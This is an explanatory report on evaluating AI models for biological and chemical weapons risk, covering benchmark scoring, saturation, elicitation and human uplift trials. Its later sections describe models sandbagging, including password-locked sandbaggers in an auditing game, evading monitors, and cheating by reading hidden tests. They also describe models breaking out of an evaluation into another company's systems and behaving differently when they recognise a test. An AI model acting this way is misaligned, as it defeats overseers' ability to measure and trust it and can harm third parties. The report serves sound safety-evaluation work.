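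Chemistry has had less attention than biology. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, published DualChem. It developed the test with the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, which chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions, selected by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctorates, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Scale says that DualChem asks realistic dual-use questions, while existing benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests.

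Scale tested about 30 models on the question set. They were typically right about 50% of the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' judgements of how serious a question was often differed from the experts', and they answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dual use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Answering a dual-use question isn't always a mistake, but the lack of this pattern is worrying because it suggests the models weren't weighing risk against benefit.

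Sehwag also said that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. That uplift could be large or zero, because the 67% score doesn't measure it and FedScoop doesn't describe any novices taking the test with and without a model. FedScoop also gives no score for human chemists, so the best models could be well above or well below a working chemist.

### Guessing and all-or-nothing scoring

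Someone who knows nothing about chemistry will get about 25% on a test with four options per question. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (s − 0.25) ÷ 0.75.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from 58.6% to 78.2% for a group of models on WMDP's chemistry questions. Correcting for random guessing among the four options lowers this range to between 45% and 71%, and lowers the experts' 60% on WMDP to 47%. The correction is crude, because people and models can often eliminate one or two options even when they can't identify the answer. In the Beam evaluation, the testers counted the letter from A to D to which a model assigned the highest probability as its choice, instead of having it write an answer. A model that would have refused or said it didn't know was therefore still scored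 as choosing an answer.

Test makers can nearly eliminate lucky guesses by asking for every correct statement on a list and giving no partial credit. SecureBio uses this format in some of its tests, and OpenAI has a similar virology test. But the format produces scores much lower than the share of statements a test-taker judges correctly. Suppose a question lists five statements and a person judges each correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is q⁵. An expert who judges 74% of the statements correctly would score 22%, and a model that judges 85% correctly would score 44%. These scores are close to the VCT results for the experts and o3. Under these invented assumptions, an improvement of only eleven percentage points in the individual judgements doubles the score. The experts' 22% therefore doesn't show that virologists are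 usually wrong about virology.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology tests that Ho and Berg plotted. By June 2025, they clearly outscored the experts on most of these tests and were approaching full marks. The VCT was the main exception.

Statisticians use item response theory to find out which questions are still informative. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b is

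P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Two models with abilities of 4 and 5 would answer an easy question with b = 0 correctly 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, so a tester would need thousands of such questions to distinguish them reliably. They would answer a question with b = 4.5 correctly 38% and 62% of the time, so a few dozen such questions would give a good idea of which model is better.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to existing biology tests. They found that many tasks no longer distinguished current models from one another, but a harder group still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers thought relevant to real risks. An overall average would understate these gains because it includes hundreds of easy questions that every model gets right.

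A test can also stop being useful while scores are still well below 100%. If the answer key contains errors, even a virologist who answered every question correctly would lose marks. SecureBio found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the VCT's answers, and it has asked how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. Nobody knows how much higher than 54% a model could score. The VCT still distinguishes between models, but it can't measure how far the best ones exceed human experts, because they have already outscored everyone who took it.

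### Leaked questions

Models may also score well by remembering answers from their training text, which can include a benchmark's questions or the papers they were based on. The usual sign of such a leak is a lower score on new questions of the same difficulty. If a model got 90% on a published set and 70% on a new one, recall would probably explain some of the difference. WMDP is particularly vulnerable to this problem because anyone can download it, including people who assemble training data.

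MedChemBench, a harmless test from OpenAI, has 99 drug-design problems based on 117 articles and patents. OpenAI says it can't rule out that its models were trained on these sources, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026). To avoid this problem, Scale AI took the questions in SciPredict only from papers that first appeared online after March 2025. That works for models trained on older text, but newer models may have been trained on the papers.

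Secret questions stay useful for longer. Scale withholds DualChem's questions, and Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. The argument is sound, though he has a commercial interest in making it. An update from NIST (2026) shows that the testing centre already had agreements with Scale, RAND and SecureBio that covered access to private benchmarks.

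Keeping questions secret makes another problem worse, because outsiders can't check whether the questions are relevant or the answers are right. Ho and Berg consider published benchmarks the only tests whose results outsiders can clearly interpret, because outsiders can read at least some of the questions. A trusted third party could hold the questions and let a few independent experts inspect them, which would reduce both problems but not fully solve either.

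### Weak comparisons with experts

The claim that o3 did better than 94% of experts refers to those who took parts of the VCT, not to virologists in general. Hindustan Times puts their number at three dozen. If there were exactly 36, o3 beat 34 of them. The 100% for later models means that they beat everyone in the same small group.

Individual scores are also noisy. An expert who would get 22% on a very long test could easily get from 5% to 40% on 20 questions by luck alone. SecureBio's experts often answer only some of a test's questions. On World-Class Bio, its 96-question test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, one expert scored higher than GPT-5.5 after answering just two questions, which is almost no evidence of how much either knows.

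*ChemExplain* (2026), a test of harmless chemistry questions, has a better comparison with human experts. Eight chemists all answered the same 600 questions, so differences between their scores don't come from having answered different questions. They averaged 73.3%, and one of them reached 94.1% in his own field. The researchers also checked whether the chemists chose the same wrong answers. If a supposedly wrong option were as good as the official answer, the chemists who missed the official answer should tend to pick it. On 414 questions that two or three chemists got wrong, they picked different wrong options 77.5% of the time, which suggests that most of the official answers were right. Eight people are too few to represent chemists in general.

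Refusals can distort comparisons too. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about especially dangerous human pathogens and did very well on the rest. SecureBio can exclude the refused questions from the score, but the score will then be too high if those questions were harder than average. Counting them as wrong would treat refusals as a lack of knowledge.

### The gap between answering and doing

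A test question is a clear description of a problem, written by someone who knew what was relevant, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, photograph the right thing and describe it properly. Biology novices who took the VCT with a model's help scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, roughly half of what the latest models scored alone. This suggests that users may not benefit from much of a model's ability.

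SecureBio partly accepts the objection that asking a detailed troubleshooting question already takes expertise. It replies that tutorials and the models themselves can get people far enough to become stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems virologists think people are most likely to fail at without guidance. This makes the test relevant to novices but doesn't show that a model would help them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that a person who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

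Even on written questions, a model that is strong in one skill may be weaker in another. On MedChemBench, GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the available credit for reconstructing molecules correctly, but only about half for choosing between compounds and predicting their measured properties. OpenAI says the results don't establish whether its models can discover new medicines.

### Epoch AI's critique and the newer tests

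Ho and Berg concluded that the developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They criticized missing information as much as weak tests. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%. The threshold might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the grading rubric. Publishing a test's maximum score seems unlikely to help an attacker, though some secrecy about weapons is reasonable.

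Companies also differed greatly in how much they tested. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no information on such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Outsiders could seldom compare models from different companies except on saturated public benchmarks. Developers may have an incentive to test too little, since a worrying result brings extra restrictions. Ho and Berg therefore suggest that tests by independent organisations deserve more trust.

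Ho and Berg also found that the tests did not fully address the sceptics' arguments about laboratory skill and equipment, although they thought sceptics might be overstating the need for physical skill, since not all tacit knowledge is manual. Despite their low opinion of the evidence, they judged Anthropic largely justified in adding protections for Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule out the danger. A company can reasonably take precautions against a risk it has not managed to measure.

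The tests have changed considerably since then. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's aim as moving beyond "does the model know biology" to whether a model expands harmful capabilities. In one of SecureBio's newer tests, a model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. This task is much closer to real work than a quiz is, although it is done entirely on a computer.

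OpenAI now uses an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, so models can't guess from a list of answers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also lists tests in which the model predicts laboratory results. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model.) For GPT-6.2, the company did more to avoid testing the model on answers it had already seen. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model reads a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. No model can have memorised these results, but 21 is a very small sample. If a model called 15 of them correctly (71%), its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 48% and 89%.

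Comparing companies has become easier. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, all run with identical settings, and also plans to use it to detect saturation. xAI, one of the four companies that had nothing to report in 2025, now says that it tests biological capability before each release and works with outside evaluators.

Physical skill remains the hardest thing to test in this way. The GPT-6.2 system card includes an exercise by the company Sequitur Research in which the model runs as much of a laboratory workflow as it can, using harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A good result would show that the model can plan and direct the work, but not that a person following its instructions could do it by hand.

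## Getting a model to show its full ability

A model may do poorly in a simulated laboratory because it can't direct the work, or only because the testers gave it the wrong tools or stopped it too early. A few successes are enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, provided it didn't cheat. To conclude that it lacks the ability, testers must show that they tried hard enough to find it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests can't yet rule out any given harmful ability.

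Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to get a model's best performance. How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which one developer promises to match the resources of the attackers in each threat scenario, using better prompts, extra tools, several copies of the model working together and further training. The reviewers gave this passage a score of 75%, partly because the developer hadn't said what resources it assumed those attackers had.

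### Which version to test

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Testing an early checkpoint gives evaluators more time before the release, but the final model may be better or worse. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, received an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that version was stronger at AI research than the released one. Evaluators could run the slow tests on an early checkpoint and repeat the most informative ones on the final model.

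Users get the final model, but it may refuse to do the test. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, the final model refused, so Anthropic relied on a helpful-only version, which fell well short of running a campaign by itself. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) ranks a helpful-only version above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the same kind of task, a ranking that refusals would have hidden.

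A helpful-only version can also differ from the final model in other ways, because its training was different. Evaluators can check for this by giving both versions harmless tasks about as hard as the dangerous ones. If the helpful-only version does clearly worse, its failures on dangerous tasks are weaker evidence that the final model lacks the ability to do them.

### Tools, time and computing

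A model can do little on its own except write text. To let it act, testers put it in a scaffold, which is software that runs its commands, returns the results and keeps a record of its progress. A weak scaffold can make a capable model fail, for example by losing the record of what the model did an hour earlier.

Testers also choose how much a model may reason before it answers. For its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran capability tests at the maximum reasoning setting to get an "upper bound". It ran safety tests at the lowest setting because most use happens at that setting. The maximum is the right choice for a capability test, but the result is an upper bound only for the prompts and tools that OpenAI tried.

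The other main limit is the budget, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how the budget affects the difficulty of the cyber tasks that models can do. The best models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. A tester who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated the length of the tasks these models could do by a factor of seven.

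Other subjects show smaller gains. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on harmless benchmarks. They also tested whether a fixed budget works better as one long attempt or ten short ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → larger budget (tokens) | Average gain, percentage points | Solved in one long attempt | Solved at least once in ten short attempts |
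|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Scores on the software tests rose only slightly, partly because the usual budgets were already large. But scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, rose only 0.3 points when the budget increased from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. AISI suspects extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. If so, the budget probably matters less for written advice on biology than for hacking, though none of these benchmarks concerns biological or chemical weapons. The FrontierMath figures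 come from only twelve problems.

On cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For example, a model that solves 20% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling would solve about 42% with 50 million tokens, and would need another 150 million to reach 52%. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the last score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

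An attacker could easily afford the budgets in these tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is still expensive for evaluators because they have to run many tasks several times each.

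AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit when it tracks progress over time. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task must be before they start to fail. Results at a fixed low budget are reasonable for comparing models, but they are weak evidence that a model is safe. The comparison also depends on the budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

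### How many attempts to count

If a model solves a task with probability p in each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model succeeds on 10% of independent attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An evaluator could truthfully report either figure for the same model.

The 65% figure is the right one if an attacker can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked. This is often true of software, because the attacker can test it by running it. The 10% figure is the right one if a failure would alert the victim or use up scarce material, or if the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, a novice with ten different explanations for a failed experiment may be no better off than with one. Evaluators should report both figures and say which one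 fits the threat scenario.

Another way to compare them is by the average cost per success. If each attempt costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, the attacker pays an average of $100 per success. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that on difficult tasks this cost first falls as the budget per attempt grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

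The 65% is also correct only if the 10% is the success rate on a single task. A model that averages 10% across 100 tasks might have a 10% chance on each of them, in which case ten attempts at each would solve about 65. Or it might always solve the same ten, and more attempts wouldn't add any. Testers have to repeat each task to tell these cases apart, and a few repeats aren't enough. Five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 45% (at 95% confidence), and it takes 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%.

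Feedback between attempts can also raise scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers. Repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they didn't. Both figures count a question as solved if any answer was right. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who trusted the last answer would have gotten a worse result than the score suggests.

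### Whether to train the model further

Prompts and tools may not bring out an ability that a little extra training would. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues for using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, in tests of dangerous abilities. If an ability doesn't appear even after this training, the developer has a stronger argument that the model lacks it. But a model that recognised the purpose of the training could avoid succeeding, so there would be no successes to reward.

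Extra training can also teach a model something it couldn't do before, so a higher score alone doesn't show whether the model already had the ability. The difference matters little for an open-weight model, which attackers can train themselves. For a model that stays on the company's servers, the score after training may overstate what users could get from the model, but it gives some idea of what better prompts might achieve later.

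### Refusals that look like inability

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 42 of the other 60. Its score is 42%, but without refusals it might have solved between 42 and 82 tasks. Evaluators can find open refusals by reading the transcripts, and can narrow the range by running a helpful-only version of the model on the same tasks.

A model can also give a vague answer or leave out a necessary step without openly refusing. Anthropic looked for this in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, covering two partly trained checkpoints, the final model and a helpful-only version. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to the company's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The grader may mistake a deliberate error for an accidental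 one, especially on subjects where its own knowledge is weak.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms in a test. It would be most dangerous in tests for national security and public health risks, because a developer might release a capable model with too few safeguards after a low score. A related problem is evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so awareness alone doesn't show sandbagging.

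*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by researchers at AISI and two other organisations of whether evaluators could catch sandbagging models. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave honest models odd habits as decoys. The other team had 160 hours of staff time to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it missed one sandbagger and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers.

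The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it also improved some of the honest models. Evaluators can therefore use training to remove sandbagging without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. This result may not carry over to other models. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in a model with a trained-in password than in one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

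When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests, without being detected. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which is one of the main things evaluators read to find sandbagging. These results give some cause for concern, but they show only that the model can sandbag when pushed, not that it would choose to do so in a weapons test.

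Models now commonly show awareness that they are being evaluated. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour were modest so far. In reviews of whether its models behave well, rather than tests of weapons knowledge, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimated how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed behaviour. Measures of awareness can also conflict. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that what the model wrote pointed to more awareness than in recent models, while Anthropic's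 automated audits pointed to less.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models performed in a test of respecting warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although a model might be expected to behave better when it recognises a test. Many had guessed what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they identified the purpose correctly, but in 23% of those where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The match between test and real cases was only approximate, but the result suggests that evaluators can't correct for awareness by adjusting every score in the same direction.

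### Cheating

A model's score can also overstate its ability. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On some tasks, the model gained access to hidden tests or to code containing the expected answer.

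METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which here means the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
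| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

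In a cyber test, cheating can be evidence of a dangerous ability. According to CSIS, OpenAI models broke out of an evaluation in July 2026 and entered Hugging Face's systems to get test solutions. An evaluator who recorded only a failed test would have missed the most important result, which was that the models could escape the test and enter another company's systems.

Newer models seem to cheat less, at least in some tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports cheating rates measured by the testing company Gray Swan, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a model that recognises a trap may cheat less there than elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with an obvious shortcut, but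 in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment covers only one task and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason not to treat a low cheating rate as proof of honesty.

### Allowing for improvement after release

Evaluators leave a safety margin between the best score they obtained and the level they would consider dangerous, because users find better ways of working with a model after its release and falling prices make larger budgets affordable.

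No formula gives the right size for this gap. If an evaluator had measured the best models' cyber ability at 2 hours with AISI's smaller budget and allowed for a fourfold improvement, they would have expected at most 8 hours, but the models reached 14 with the larger budget. On HealthBench, the same allowance would have been far too cautious, because a much larger budget made almost no difference. Evaluators also can't tell from past gains how much a technique that hasn't been invented yet will add.

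Evaluators sometimes also extend a judgement to future models. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating without human control. METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found an improvement in line with the trend, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. The earlier judgement held up for this one successor, but that is little evidence of how much better people might learn to use a model they already have.

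The right margin also depends on what happens if it is too small. A company that hosts its own model can still add safeguards later, so it can reasonably accept a narrower margin than a company that releases the weights. But a wide margin can lead to restrictions on legitimate research with a model that would never have become dangerous.

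## Trials of people working at a computer with a model

Even a very capable model is little help to someone who asks the wrong questions or can't recognise a bad answer. Evaluators therefore test what people can do with a model by running controlled uplift trials, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. In the simplest trials, participants work at a computer and submit a written plan, a set of answers or a program, without handling any biological material.

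### How a controlled trial works

Testers first recruit people who resemble the attacker in their threat scenario, because a trial with professors would reveal little about novices. Security concerns limit whom they can recruit. In the trial described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check. It also limited the number of participants, partly because each repeat of the trial would teach more people about biological threats. Each task covered a different process and biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one working method.

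The testers then assign participants to groups at random. If people could choose, those who are good with computers might all pick the model, and the testers would mistake the participants' skill for an effect of the model. With random assignment, such differences arise only by chance and tend to shrink as the groups get larger. Both groups have the internet, so the trial measures what the model adds beyond a search engine. They get the same task and time limit, since otherwise one group might do better only by working longer. OpenAI also trained the model group in prompting, because people new to chatbots might do badly at first and improve with a little practice.

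Experts grade the work without knowing who had the model, because a grader who expects the model to help might give its users the benefit of the doubt. They use a rubric that assigns marks to each part of an answer. In OpenAI's trial, a virologist graded each answer, a second expert confirmed the grade, and a model checked it again. Blinding can still fail if the style of an answer reveals which group wrote it. OpenAI noticed that people with the model wrote longer and more detailed answers. The extra length could also raise scores by itself, because people who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

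Testers should decide how to compare the groups before they see the results. If they compare 20 independent outcomes and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Another is to name one main outcome in advance and register it publicly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the researchers in the 153-person laboratory trial registered their design before participants started and their statistical plan before unblinding.

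### RAND's trial with teams

RAND ran one of the first trials with an internet-only group (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Twelve main teams, each with three researchers, played malicious groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two chatbots available in summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan and could spend up to 80 hours per person.

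Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. They first scored the plans alone, then heard the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores and scored them again. RAND combined the two kinds of feasibility into a viability score:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 points and those without averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 64% of the time. The published team scores give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the trial does not establish whether chatbots made plans better or worse. Every main team's plan was too flawed to count as satisfactory.

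Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added two teams that had a chatbot and operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. A third extra team, made up of people skilled at getting past safeguards, scored highest at 5.24, but mainly because of its careful reading of scientific papers, not the chatbot. Its score was also not quite comparable with the others, because only four experts graded it and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

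Each scenario had only one internet-only team, so a single unusual team could change the comparison. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and got the lowest score among them. Both chatbot teams in that scenario scored higher, but it is hard to tell how much of their lead came from the chatbots.

RAND's conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time is stronger than its result supports, because the teams used chatbots with safeguards. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The other refused less often, but its users spent time checking its answers. The null result could mean that the models lacked useful knowledge, that safeguards kept them from providing it, or that the trial was too small to detect a benefit.

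### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. In a session of up to five hours, everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it.

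| Average gain with GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (all key steps present) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness (all necessary details present) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction. OpenAI acknowledged that its accuracy result would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. It also argued that standard statistics are too strict here because they mainly guard against false alarms, while missing a real danger could do far more harm. This is a good reason to accept more false alarms, but testers need to make that decision before seeing the data. Choosing total accuracy as the only measure afterward would bring back the risk of chance findings that the correction is meant to reduce.

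The experts' larger gain (0.88, compared with 0.25 for students) could come from differences between the people, the version of the model they used, or chance, so it doesn't show that people need expertise to benefit from a model. OpenAI gave the experts a research-only GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version with its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and students spent time trying to get around the safeguards. To separate the effect of the people from the effect of the version, OpenAI would have had to give both versions to both kinds of participant.

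What a trial measures also depends on which version of the model participants use. RAND's trial and the student half of OpenAI's measured how much help an attacker could get from a public chatbot, while the expert half came closer to measuring how much an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. Neither version of GPT-4 could search the web or run programs, so even the experts may have got less help from it than they could have if it had better tools.

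*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, describes a third trial, which gave some participants those tools. Pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, document retrieval and the ability to run code. Experts graded the plans, and Meta found no significant benefit from Llama 3, either overall or for chemical and biological scenarios separately.

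Soon after the RAND and OpenAI trials, Walsh (2024) warned against treating their findings as conclusive. He was right, and the two trials' results agree better than their summaries suggest. OpenAI's experts gained 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and RAND's data don't rule out a gain of about 0.8 on a nine-point scale. Together, the trials make it unlikely that the models of 2023 gave a very large benefit, at least on these tasks, but they could easily have missed a moderate one.

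### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has repeated such trials as its models improved. It reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 in 2024, though Peppin and colleagues noted that Anthropic had not fully reported the method or the statistical significance. In early 2025, it again found a mild benefit for novices who wrote plans to acquire a biological weapon, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

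The benefit was larger for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Novices with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet (roughly 63% compared with 25%). The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.5 later that year, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without.

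Anthropic's 2026 trials for Claude Mythos Preview also used biologists with doctorates. The 33 participants worked with various models or with none. Those with Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the available marks, and those with only the internet averaged 37%. The difference was statistically significant, unlike those in the 2024 trials. The experts who graded the plans considered none of them fully viable.

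The three ratios fell from 2.5 to 2 to 1.7 as the models improved, but they aren't enough to determine whether Mythos Preview helps people more or less than Opus 4 did. The trials used different tasks and rubrics, and the baseline score limits the ratio. Novices who score 25% without a model can improve at most fourfold, while experts who score 37% can improve at most 2.7-fold. To compare the two models, Anthropic would have to give both to similar people and set them the same task.

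The three trials show that recent models can greatly improve what both novices and experts write about a biological weapon. This evidence is more convincing than the earlier results because the gains are large and appear in several trials with different participants. But Anthropic designed the tasks and ran the trials on its own products, and outsiders can't inspect the rubrics. A rubric that gives marks for many easy details would produce a large gain even if the model never helped with the hardest steps.

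### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mostly at Scale AI and SecureBio, used existing tests instead of attack plans. They gave novices problems from eight collections, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the model condition could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4, and could compare the models' answers as an attacker would.

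Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.5 times as high. People with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper's summary calls them "4.16× more accurate", which is misleading because the figure is an odds ratio. Starting from 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with models, which would be a large improvement even at the lower end.

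| Task set | Form of the task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose all correct statements about a laboratory problem | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Same format, on practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, one of three tasks | Write code for a problem with gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
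| Long-Form Virology | Work through a long design problem in virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

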